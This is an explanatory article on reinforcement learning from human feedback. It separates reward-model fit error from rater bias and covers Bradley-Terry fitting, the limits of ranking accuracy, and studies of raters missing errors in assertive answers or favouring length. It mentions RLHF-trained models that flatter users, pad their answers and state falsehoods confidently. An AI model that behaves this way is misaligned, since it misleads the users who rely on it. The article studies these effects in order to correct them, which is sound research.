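# Reward model error and rater bias in RLHF: telling them apart and correcting each

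## Reward models, raters and the two sources of error

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models using people's judgments of the models' responses. People compare a language model's responses, and a second model, the reward model, learns from their choices to score each response. Further training then pushes the language model toward responses with high scores. Researchers first used the method on simple simulated robots and Atari games. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained with RLHF to follow written instructions of all kinds. The method is now a common stage in training chatbots.

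A model trained with RLHF may flatter its users, pad its answers or state falsehoods with confidence. This can happen because the reward model misrepresents the raters' choices, or because it represents them correctly but the raters favoured flattery, padding or confidence. The trained model may look the same in either case, and fixing one cause can leave the other in place.

### From a prompt to a trained model

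RLHF starts with a language model already trained on a large body of text and, usually, on demonstration answers written by people. Developers take a prompt, sample two or more responses from the model, and ask a rater (a person who compares or scores responses) which is better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of such ratings. A user asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. One response read "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and recommended checking a current source. The rater chose the second.

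That choice is one training label, and it is already ambiguous. The chosen answer is more accurate, longer and more hedged than the rejected one, and the label does not record which of these differences led the rater to choose it.

A label is also only relative. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that the chosen answer need only be better than the alternatives shown, so all of them may be wrong. Labels can also lose detail before training. An early Anthropic project let raters mark the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale, but then kept only which of the two responses they preferred.

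For InstructGPT, OpenAI used a screening test to hire about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. Each prompt therefore produced between 6 and 36 pairs, and the reward model's training set covered 33,000 prompts. The reward model was a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusted the original language model, called the policy, to raise its score on 31,000 further prompts that had no human labels. Because the reward model replaced the raters in this step, any errors it made about their preferences went into the policy unchecked until someone collected new ratings.

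### The Bradley-Terry model

Raters supply choices, but the policy needs scores. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, an assumption from 1952 about how scores produce choices. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ and $y'$ for two responses, and $r(x,y)$ for the reward, the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The model takes the chance that a rater chooses $y$ over $y'$ to be

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

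The symbol $\succ$ means "beats", and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of winning. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% chance.

Solving the formula for the reward difference gives the log-odds of the choice, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the chance of choosing $y$. Log-odds are zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below. Adding ten to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves all the predictions unchanged, so a score is meaningful only relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

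To fit the reward model, developers minimise the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)} \log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big),$$

where $y^+$ is the response that the rater chose, $y^-$ the one that the rater rejected, and the sum runs over all the labelled pairs. If the chosen response leads by 2, the pair adds 0.13 to the loss. If it trails by 2, the pair adds 2.13. When raters split 60 to 40 on a pair, the loss for that pair is lowest at a lead of 0.405, the log-odds of 60%, so the fit aims at the rate of choice as well as the winner. Nothing in the loss refers to whether the chosen response was any good.

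### What training on the reward does to the policy

The last step trades reward against distance from where the policy began. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, write the goal for the policy $\pi$ on a prompt $x$ as maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(x,y)] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}\big).$$

The first term is the average reward of the responses that the policy writes. In the second, $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the policy before this stage, and KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new distribution of responses has moved from the old one. The number $\beta$ sets the pressure: the larger it is, the less the penalty matters. (Conventions differ. Liu and colleagues multiply the penalty by a weight $\tau$, which equals $1/\beta$ here.)

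If training could reach the exact optimum, the result would have a simple form:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}.$$

Each response's old probability is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, and the sign $\propto$ means that the results are then rescaled to sum to one. Real algorithms only approximate this. The rescaling cancels in the ratio of two responses' probabilities, and taking logarithms shows that the policy's log-odds of writing $y$ rather than $y'$ equal its old log-odds plus $\beta$ times the reward difference.

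An error of size $e$ in the reward difference moves the policy's log-odds by $\beta e$, whatever its source. Strong optimisation can turn a small gap in reward into a large change in behaviour, and exact theorems describe this effect for flattery.

### Two gaps between four quantities

Four things can differ for any given pair of responses, and all of them fit on the log-odds scale.

The standard is what developers want the ratings to measure, such as correctness or the user's considered interest. One way to quantify it is to imagine a panel of careful experts with plenty of time and ask how often they would choose each response. People can dispute which standard is right, but a developer needs one to call any rating wrong. OpenAI in effect used two for InstructGPT. It told raters to put helpfulness to the user first when labeling training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first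 in the final evaluation, "since this is what we really care about". A rater who followed the training instructions perfectly could still be biased when judged by the second standard.

The raters' choice rate is the chance that a rater drawn at random from the population prefers $y$ to $y'$. A dataset only estimates this rate, and with 100 ratings of one pair the estimate is typically off by about five percentage points.

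*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) defines the population-optimal reward as the reward that minimises the expected loss when the choice rates are known exactly and any response may receive any score. This idealised reward is unaffected by a shortage of ratings or by limits on the network.

The trained reward is what developers actually get: the output of one network after fitting to one finite set of choices.

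Let $s$ be the log-odds under the standard, $h$ the log-odds of the raters' choices, and $\hat d$ the difference in trained reward between the two responses. Then

$$\hat d - s \;=\; \underbrace{(h - s)}_{\text{rater bias}} \;+\; \underbrace{(\hat d - h)}_{\text{fit error}}.$$

Rater bias is a systematic gap between how raters choose and what the standard requires. Fit error is the gap between what the reward model predicts and how the rater population actually chooses. By definition, the two add up to the reward model's total error relative to the standard. Researchers can estimate them separately, using expert judgments for rater bias and enough fresh ratings for fit error.

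The first gap arises when the assumptions behind RLHF's ratings fail. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists these assumptions: each rater has a preference about the response, the rating task captures it, and pooling the ratings recovers the true signal where raters disagree. Any of them can fail in a way that skews the ratings in a consistent direction. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a clear example, a rater who rewards confidence even though the answer is wrong.

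Rater bias differs from label noise, which consists of random mistakes that favour no particular kind of response. Suppose the true rate of preference for one response in a pair is 40% and raters press the wrong button one time in ten. The recorded rate becomes 42%. Such mistakes pull every rate toward 50% but never past it, whereas bias can move a rate past 50%. Collecting more ratings reduces chance variation but not bias, because a population that picks the worse answer 60% of the time will do so in a million ratings as in a hundred. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes this argument for raters who work in distress and derives that their shared bias can survive pooling and enter the reward, although its parameter values are illustrative and have not yet been measured.

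### How a reward model can miss its raters

The population-optimal reward splits the second gap into two parts. The part between the raters' choice rates and the population-optimal reward comes only from the form of the model. The part between the population-optimal reward and the trained reward comes from limited data, limited capacity, and any failure of training to find the best fit.

The Bradley-Terry model gives each response a single score, and real choices need not fit that form. Suppose raters compare three responses, A, B and C, equally often. They choose A over B 55% of the time, A over C 55%, and B over C 90%. No set of scores reproduces all three rates, because if A scores higher than B, and B beats C 90% of the time, the formula requires A to beat C more than 90% of the time. Halpern and colleagues prove that the best possible fit ranks responses by their average win rate against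 the other candidates, a rule known in voting theory as the Borda count. B averages 67.5% and A averages 55%, so B gets the higher reward even though raters prefer A to both B and C. Even with unlimited ratings, the fitted reward implies that A beats B about 41% of the time, when raters chose A 55% of the time.

The outcome also depends on which pairs the developers ask about. If they drop the comparison of B with C from the example, the two remaining rates fit perfectly and A ranks first again, even though the raters' preferences have not changed. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves more generally that whenever Bradley-Terry cannot capture the preferences exactly, the best-fitting reward depends on the distribution the responses come from. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) describes the fitted reward as a compression of the raters' log-odds, shaped partly by the choice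 of comparisons, and constructs a case in which this reward ranks the second-best response first.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, used a simulation to separate the effect of the reward model's form from the effect of data. They built one artificial population whose choices obeyed Bradley-Terry and a second whose choices violated it, with the same best-fitting reward for both. Then they trained small networks on growing samples. With 128 comparisons, the predicted choice rates were off by an average of 6.9 percentage points for the first population and 10.2 for the second. With 131,072 comparisons, the errors were 2.8 and 6.6 points. The learned scores approached the same target in both cases, but that target couldn't fully reproduce the second population's choices. The simulation had only 16 items, and it doesn't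 measure how badly real raters violate Bradley-Terry.

The remaining cause of fit error is the reward model's limited capacity. A reward model must score responses that nobody has rated, so it computes every score from shared parameters, and changing one score changes others. If each response's score could be set independently, the fitted scores would always match a unanimous preference between two responses. Halpern and colleagues present a theorem by Ge and co-workers showing that this guarantee fails when the reward must be a weighted sum of fixed features. In some populations, every rater prefers one response but the fitted reward ranks the other higher, because the weights are fitted mainly to the directions in which most comparisons lie. The theorem proves that such populations exist but doesn't establish how common they are.

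*Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) shows that the shortfall of a trained reward model is at most the sum of a stochastic term, from the finite sample, and an approximation term, from what the network cannot represent. A bigger network shrinks the approximation term but tends to enlarge the stochastic term for a given number of ratings. The "true" reward in this bound is the one that generates the raters' choices. If the raters are biased, that reward includes their bias, and the model would reproduce it even if both terms were zero.

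### The example in numbers

Suppose two answers to a question are equally accurate and one is longer. A careful expert panel picks the longer answer 40% of the time, because the extra text adds little. The raters pick it 60% of the time. The trained reward model's scores imply a 75% chance of picking it. In log-odds, these are −0.405, +0.405 and +1.099. The raters are 0.81 above the panel and the reward model is 0.69 above the raters, for a total gap of 1.50.

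The 75% is the probability implied by the difference between the reward model's two scores. The scores are fixed, so the model ranks the same answer in a given pair higher every time. Counting how often the longer answer wins would be misleading, because if raters chose the longer answer 60% of the time on every pair of this kind, a reward model with no fit error would score it higher on all of them.

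The errors are subtracted in log-odds rather than percentages because the policy responds to reward differences, and equal steps in percentage points can be very unequal steps in reward. Going from 50% to 59% takes 0.36 in log-odds, while going from 90% to 99% takes 2.40. The percentage-point differences, 20 and 15, also add up, but they don't measure the reward differences that the policy responds to.

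If the policy trains with $\beta = 3$ from even odds between the two answers, a reward that matched the panel would lead it to write the longer answer 23% of the time. A reward that matched the raters would raise that to 77%, and the trained reward raises it to 96%. The 96% alone is not enough to identify the cause, because raters who chose the longer answer 75% of the time and a reward model that copied them exactly would have produced the same policy. In that case the whole 1.50 would be rater bias, and work on the reward model's accuracy would be wasted.

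The two errors can also be in opposite directions. Suppose the panel and raters are the same as before, but the reward model hasn't learned the raters' preference for length, perhaps because the longer answers in its training data often had other faults. Its scores now imply a 45% probability that the longer answer is preferred.

| | Panel | Raters | Reward model | Rater bias | Fit error | Total |
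|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors add | 40% | 60% | 75% | +0.81 | +0.69 | +1.50 |
| Errors partly cancel | 40% | 60% | 45% | +0.81 | −0.61 | +0.20 |

The second reward model is close to the standard only because its two errors mostly cancel. If its developers collect more ratings and train a larger network until the fit error is gone, the total error rises from 0.20 to 0.81. The reward model then does better on every measure that compares it with its raters, but the policy gets worse. If they instead corrected only the ratings and the fit error stayed at −0.61, the reward model would be 0.61 below the panel, with an implied rate of about 27%.

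### What accuracy on held-out ratings measures

Developers mostly judge a reward model by setting aside some of the raters' choices and counting how often the model scores the chosen response higher. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) describes this measure, called ranking accuracy, as the primary metric in use, and says a main reason for its popularity is that it relies on human preference labels and so requires no access to the true reward.

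With that substitution, the measurement no longer captures rater bias. For example, in 1,000 held-out pairs like the one above, the raters would choose the longer answer about 600 times. A reward model that always scores the longer answer higher would then get about 60%, and if the pairs differ only in length, no model can be expected to do better. A reward model that agrees with the panel's majority and scores the shorter answer higher would get about 40%, even though it is closer to the standard.

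InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of raters in their training set with 72.4% accuracy. When OpenAI divided the raters into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth, accuracy was 69.6%, so the models had learned something that carried over to new raters. But the test can't rule out a bias that all five groups share, such as favoring confident answers, because both accuracies could be the same with or without it.

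The reward model's 72.4% accuracy also doesn't show that fit error was small. A perfect model of the raters would predict a rater's choice more often than the 72.6% of the time that two raters agreed with each other. For example, on a pair that splits raters 60 to 40, two random raters agree 52% of the time, while a model that always picks the majority's choice matches a random rater 60% of the time.

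Accuracy also ignores how strongly a reward model prefers one answer to another. In the worked example, a reward model that predicts a 60% preference and one that predicts 75% rank every pair the same way, so they get identical accuracy scores and the whole fit error of 0.69 is missed. A calibration test, which compares predicted probabilities with actual rates, could catch it. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) tested the calibration of reward models from the public benchmark RewardBench 2 and found that well-calibrated models tend to be accurate, but the correlation is imperfect, so a model can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

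Training a policy on the reward and asking people whether they like the result can fail to reveal rater bias. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that this evaluation relies on human approval, the same signal that trained the reward model, so failures in training and evaluation are correlated. If the raters like padding, a policy that has learned to pad its answers will pass the evaluation.

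## How raters' systematic errors arise and enter the labels

A developer can't measure rater bias without deciding what the ratings should measure, and many developers leave this vague. OpenAI told InstructGPT's raters to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". A rater could judge this by OpenAI's policy, by their own opinion, or by what most people would think, and these standards can lead to different ratings.

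### Three accounts of what raters do

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three accounts of the rater's role. Under the extension account, raters stand in for developers who don't have time to judge every case. A good rater answers as the developer would, and a developer who disagrees with a rating has no reason to keep it.

Under the evidence account, raters know something the developer doesn't, so a developer who ignores them loses information. Raters may report a fact, such as whether an answer is true, or a community's opinion, such as whether most people would find a remark offensive.

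Under the authority account, raters are something like a small legislature. They represent the public, and the developer has delegated part of the decision to them. Their judgment counts because of who they are, whether or not it matches any outside standard.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a crude joke. One response tells the joke, the other politely declines, and the rater picks the joke. The developer has a policy against crude humour.

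| Account | What the rating should match | Is picking the joke an error? |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | The developer's own judgment | Yes |
| Evidence about a fact | The fact, here whether the joke does harm | Only if it does harm |
| Evidence about a community | What the community thinks | Not if most people find the joke acceptable |
| Authority | Nothing beyond the panel's own decision | No, by definition |

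Each account sets the standard $s$ to a different quantity. Under the authority account, with a representative panel, $s$ equals the raters' log-odds $h$, so rater bias is zero by definition and all of the reward model's error is fit error. Only the procedure can still go wrong, either because a rater misreads the question or because the panel is a poor sample of the public.

The account also determines which checks make sense. Comparing raters' answers with the developer's own makes sense under the extension account. Agreement between raters is a good sign if they are all tracking the developer's view or a fact, but not if the panel represents a divided public.

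Real projects mix the accounts. OpenAI wrote of InstructGPT that "we are aligning to our preferences", and when it hired raters, it counted it against applicants if they agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time. Both fit the extension account. But OpenAI also asked applicants how well they could recognise sensitive speech about different groups, which makes more sense if raters know things that the researchers don't. Anthropic's 2022 project mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not screen them for agreement, which Coyne reads as the evidence account. Jury learning, a 2022 method, is an example of the authority account, because a developer chooses which groups of raters decide a question and in what proportion.

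When the instructions are unclear, each rater interprets them in their own way. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* points out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. Each rater can be consistent, so asking the same one twice won't expose the problem.

Coyne recommends splitting the rating task into separate dimensions and choosing an account for each. Factual accuracy fits the evidence account fairly plainly. The clearest measurements of rater bias concern accuracy, because researchers can look up the answer.

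### Why choices alone cannot reveal bias

Suppose the developer has chosen as the standard what the rater, on reflection, values in an answer. The developer still cannot infer the rater's bias from the rater's choices, however many there are, without further assumptions.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward function, which represents what the person values, and a planner, which turns those values into behaviour and contains all of the person's biases and shortcuts. An observer sees only the behaviour. Their first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour.

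For example, a rater might pick the longer of two equally accurate answers 60% of the time, a choice rate of +0.405 in log-odds. This rate is the sum $v + b$, where $v$ is what the rater's values alone would produce and $b$ is the push from bias. The rater may mildly like length and have no bias, so $v = 0.405$ and $b = 0$. The rater may instead prefer to read the short answer but take length as a sign of effort, so $v = -0.405$ and $b = 0.81$. Or the rater may not care about length but tend to click on whichever answer fills more of the screen, so $v = 0$ and $b = 0.405$.

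All three explanations predict the same 60%. If length affects raters the same way on other pairs, the explanations predict the same choices there too. A million more ratings would measure the sum very precisely but wouldn't show how much of it comes from length.

Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring the simplest explanations of a person's behaviour leads to useless ones. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. One of the simplest explanations says that the person values nothing and acts by reflex. Another says that the person values exactly what they do and does it perfectly. A third says that the person hates everything they do and always picks the worst option. Each needs a program barely longer than one that only describes the behaviour.

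The explanation that most people would find reasonable, such as that a rater cares about accuracy but is swayed by confidence, is longer than the shortest one because it has to describe the values and the biases separately. Reversing the sign of every value gives another explanation of about the same length. These results are partly informal. Program length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the reasonable explanation is the shortest.

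Fitting a Bradley-Terry reward to choices resembles the second of the useless explanations. It assumes that raters value whatever they tend to choose, apart from some randomness, so it counts every bias as a value. This assumption is a workable default, but the data can't confirm it.

Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and co-workers to show that whatever a machine does after observing the person, some reward function consistent with the observations makes its loss at least half of the worst possible. Ruling out such reward functions requires a normative assumption, which is a claim about what people value or how they go wrong that can't be learned from observing their behaviour. People make such assumptions about each other all the time, and often agree on who is being irrational. One such assumption, which few people would dispute, is that a rater who picked a false answer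 would not have wanted it had they known it was false.

### What a nearly correct model of the rater buys

Researchers assume a model of how people choose and hope it is accurate enough. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied how accurate it has to be when rewards are inferred from demonstrations. In this setting, a person performs a task and an algorithm finds the reward that makes the person's actions most likely.

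The paper's negative result applies to any task with continuous actions, any dataset and any assumed model of the person. In each case, there is a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes, and whose most likely actions are the ones in the dataset, but for whom the inferred reward is badly wrong. The squared error in the reward's parameters exceeds half of its largest possible value. The construction changes the person's behaviour only in a tiny window around each recorded action. The paper acknowledges that no real bias is likely to look like that.

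The positive result needs two assumptions. First, the data must single out one true reward, which sets aside the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. Second, both the real person's behaviour and the assumed model must be strongly log-concave in the reward parameters. Roughly, this requires choices to respond to reward in a steady way: if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never sends them back to vanilla. Then

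$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\tilde\theta - \theta^{*}\big\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^{*}\,\|\,\tilde\pi)\big].$$

$\theta^{*}$ stands for the true reward parameters and $\tilde\theta$ for the inferred ones. The person behaves according to $\pi^{*}$, the researcher assumes $\tilde\pi$, and KL measures the divergence between them. The constant $c$ measures how sharply the log-probability of an action curves as the reward changes.

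The bound limits the squared error, so halving the guaranteed error requires cutting the divergence between the model of the person and the person's actual behavior to a quarter. Even a small divergence can allow a sizeable error. If a rater's values imply picking the longer answer 40% of the time but the rater picks it 60% of the time, the divergence is only 0.08, yet the inferred reward difference is off by 0.81. The guarantee also weakens where raters nearly agree, because the curvature is lower there. For a Bradley-Terry choice between two responses, the curvature is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of picking one of them. It is 0.25 at an even split and 0.05 at 95%.

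Hong and colleagues tested the bound on simulated agents that were short-sighted or overconfident, and on 10 people playing Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft. The players misjudged gravity and often crashed before moving far enough sideways. The error in the inferred reward shrank smoothly as the assumed model moved closer to how people played.

That is encouraging for anyone hoping to model raters' biases, although none of the experiments involved comparing text. They also depended on knowing the true reward, which RLHF developers usually don't know. The researchers knew it because they had placed the landing pad themselves.

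### Evidence from outside the choices

Separating raters' values from their biases requires a fact other than the raters' choices. The best such fact is the right answer, but a stated rule can also work if the raters were supposed to follow it.

In summarisation research, a summary counts as faithful only if the source document supports every sentence in it. Most benchmarks, however, ask people for a single verdict on the whole summary. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) used five language models to judge each sentence separately across four widely used benchmarks. The human verdicts correlated better with the average of these sentence scores than with the result of applying the strict rule to them. A ten-sentence summary with one invented claim fails the rule but has an average score of 90%, and people tend to accept it.

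Language models scored the sentences, so their mistakes could have distorted the comparison. But in a manual review, a substantial fraction of the summaries that people had labelled faithful did contain factual errors, which supports the result.

Raters' stated priorities can be a weaker guide to what they reward than their concrete requests are. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared what people said they wanted from AI responses with what they rewarded. Length influenced their choices most, although the survey of priorities never mentioned it. In unprompted comments, 24% of participants asked at least once for something longer or more detailed, and 7% for something shorter or more concise. These requests tracked how much each person's choices depended on length, and the stated priorities added no detectable information (p = 0.17).

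A developer who used such a survey as the standard would therefore compare choices with survey answers that barely relate to them. The comments suggest that people's preference for length is partly conscious, which makes it harder to call all of it bias.

Researchers can also record how people read. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) pairs preference judgments with estimates of which words a reader looked at. In one example, a user asks for flavourings to mix into beef patties. One response suggests a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix. The other digresses to mayonnaise and its use as a weapon, and is marked as chosen. The reader's gaze lingered on the remark about the weapon. Such a trace can show that something held a rater's attention, or that the rater skipped the paragraph with the mistake in it, but not whether the rater liked what they read.

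### Confident answers and missed errors

Checking a response's facts takes raters more effort than noticing its tone. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested how this difference affects ratings.

In their first experiment, crowdworkers checked 900 outputs for ten kinds of error. The outputs came from four language models and from human-written references. A separate group gave each output an overall score from 1 to 5. The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most. Factual errors and misstatements of the user's text also lowered it, but by much less.

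The experiment deliberately included some outputs that answered a different prompt from the one shown. Raters correctly marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked them as less factual, even though they had been instructed to judge facts regardless of the request. They seem to have found faults that weren't there because they had already decided the response was bad.

In the second experiment, the researchers used a hidden instruction to make the models answer in either an assertive, authoritative tone or a cautious, uncertain one. Other instructions varied the complexity of the language. Crowdworkers judged 1,500 outputs, and the researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each kind of error. The percentages below are the shares of responses marked as containing a factual error, excluding refusals.

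| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive and authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but they still reported far fewer errors than the researchers did, and the gap grew as the answers became more assertive. The crowdworkers' error rate was more than half of the researchers' rate on cautious answers and about a tenth of it on assertive ones. The assertive answers were the most accurate group by the crowdworkers' ratings but the least accurate by the researchers'.

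The exact figures are uncertain. If the 300 checked examples were spread evenly over the five conditions, each of the researchers' percentages rests on about 60 responses and has a standard error of around five points. The 22-point gap for assertive answers is far larger than that, but the researchers' ordering of the three conditions is much less certain. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter, with fewer claims to get wrong. The researchers knew what they were testing, and they describe their labels as useful but not strictly unbiased.

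Answers rated more assertive also tended to be rated higher in quality (a correlation of 0.68), though better answers may just sound more assertive. At the same level of rated quality, Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models. Hosking and colleagues call this result preliminary because the models differed in many other ways.

Raters who had just checked for specific errors gave overall scores that tracked those errors more closely than other raters' scores did. The size of the bias therefore depends on what the task makes a rater attend to, as well as on who the rater is.

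Saving effort probably explains part of this. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checking labels filled in by an AI system showed a weak tendency to report fewer errors than existed, which saved them work. Those who liked AI less were more accurate because they let fewer wrong labels stand. Bonuses for the best performers made no meaningful difference. Since participants corrected labels rather than comparing responses, the study supports the mechanism but doesn't estimate its size in preference data.

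### Reading raters' tendencies from the labels

Hosking and colleagues chose in advance which features to vary. Other methods start from an existing dataset and look for whatever raters seem to reward. These methods analyze the labels without using a trained reward model, so a reward model's fit error can't affect the results.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, turn each response in a pair into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one embedding from the other. A small network called a sparse autoencoder then expresses each difference in terms of 32 features, about four of which are active for a typical pair. A language model examines pairs where a feature is strongly active and describes that feature in words, such as "uses emojis". The researchers drop descriptions that fail to predict the feature on new pairs. They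 then use logistic regression to estimate how much each feature changes a response's chance of being preferred, holding length constant.

They applied this to seven datasets, and the tendencies varied widely:

- In HH-RLHF, Anthropic's 2022 dataset, responses that expressed uncertainty or deflected instead of answering directly won 14 percentage points less often.
- On Reddit, definitive and unqualified answers won 8 points more often.
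- On LMArena, a public site where users vote between models, headings, lists and bold text added 19 points, and refusing the request cost 31.

The features capture much, but not all, of what drives the choices. On average, they achieved 67% of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing. Some raters also wrote explanations, which the method did not use. At least one active feature matched the explanation in 60% of cases, compared with 33% for features picked at random from the inactive ones.

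The method finds tendencies, and deciding whether a tendency is a bias requires further investigation. In the Community Alignment dataset, responses that emphasised sustainability won 34 points less often. The raters were probably penalising digressions, as a developer would want, rather than showing hostility to environmentalism. When the researchers read the examples, they found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what the user had asked, and 75% of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. However, a reward model trained on those labels might learn to mark down sustainability even where it is relevant.

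The penalty for uncertainty in HH-RLHF is also ambiguous. Raters may be swayed by confidence, or they may reasonably dislike evasive answers. The regression estimates are correlations, so they can't show which explanation is right. Movva and colleagues also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, so their method provides little evidence about factual errors that raters miss.

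A dataset can show whether raters prefer a feature only if the paired responses differ in that feature. *Feedback Forensics* (2025), a toolkit that measures which personality traits raters reward, includes a relevance score for how often the two responses differ in a trait. For bold and italic text, the score was 0.60 in public arena data and 0.02 in PRISM. Finding no preference for bold text in PRISM would therefore be almost no evidence that its raters lack one.

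### Raters' temporary states

The rater's condition at the time might affect labels, as the response's confidence and length do. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, an audit framework dated September 2026, proposes that people who rate for long periods under strain may come to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional validation. The strain could come from disturbing prompts in the rating work or carry over from other jobs, such as content moderation, that the same workers do for the same contractors.

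The evidence for this is indirect. Studies and press reports document psychological strain among content moderators and people who label unsafe material, but there is little direct evidence of it among raters who compare responses. The framework does not measure any effect of strain on these raters' choices.

The remaining claims are predictions. Raters' preference for validation should grow with their exposure to distressing content, though only companies with access to individual raters' records could check this. Models trained on such ratings should validate more and redirect less when a user is in distress, but answer neutral questions normally. A proposed audit would test some of these predictions by giving a model 200 prompts, 50 in each of four categories, and measuring features such as how early validation appears in the response.

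The planned pilot would compare three successive training stages of Tulu 3, an open model. It would show whether the measurements are reliable and whether they vary between kinds of prompt. It could not show that raters' strain caused anything, since a company might have deliberately trained its model to sound warm. The hypothesis would be less plausible if raters' choices were stable over time after controlling for changes in topics, models and instructions.

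### Why noise washes out and bias does not

Suppose each label has a chance $q$ of recording the wrong response, whichever response that is. A true preference rate $p$ then becomes a recorded rate $p'$, with

$$p' - \tfrac12 = (1-2q)\left(p - \tfrac12\right).$$

If 30% of the labels flip at random, every preference rate ends up 40% as far from 50% as it was, so an 80% preference becomes 62%. Its log-odds fall from 1.39 to 0.49, and the reward model learns a much weaker preference in the same direction. Given enough ratings, the same response still ranks higher, as it does for any flip probability $q$ below one half.

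A systematic shift, by contrast, can create a preference where there was none. In an illustration from the rater state framework, 20% of the labels come from raters under strain, and strain raises the chance of choosing the validating response by 15 percentage points. This raises the overall rate of choosing that response by 3 points. On a pair where raters would otherwise split evenly, the rate goes from 50% to 53%, and the reward difference goes from zero to 0.12.

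Training can then enlarge the bias. A policy that starts out equally likely to write either response would write the favoured one 59% of the time at $\beta = 3$ and 77% at $\beta = 10$.

Extra ratings only make such a shift easier to mistake for a real preference. With 100 ratings of one pair, chance variation would hide a shift of three points. With 10,000, chance variation falls to half a point, and the shift stands out. Few pairs get that many ratings, but a reward model pools thousands of pairs that share a feature, so it can learn a small, consistent shift that nobody would notice in any single pair.

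Shared working conditions also make raters' errors correlated. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The correlation doesn't change the shift, but an analyst who treats the 1,000 raters as independent will be far too confident in the estimate.

In an early experiment, reward models tolerated random label errors well. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, randomly flipped labels in four public datasets and trained reward models on them, using four language models from 350 million to 7 billion parameters. With 30% of the labels flipped, most of the reward models kept more than 90% of their best accuracy. The lowest figure was 79%, for Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF. As the formula implies, increasing the noise moved the predicted probabilities toward 50% but did not reverse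 them.

These models were small by later standards, and Shen and colleagues flipped labels without regard to what the responses said, which limits what the result shows about systematic errors. Had they flipped only the pairs in which a confident wrong answer lost, the reward models would have had a consistent pattern to learn.

Raters who score inconsistently may also score systematically higher or lower than others, so their inconsistency is not always random. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* looked at how often the same person gave conflicting scores to the same or very similar material. One rater scored an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are from 0 to 100, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower than the more consistent half. Removing the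 most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

The stricter raters may have been more consistent partly because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Their consistency also doesn't prove that they were right. Still, a developer who filtered out inconsistent raters as a routine way to reduce noise would also make the dataset stricter about harm.

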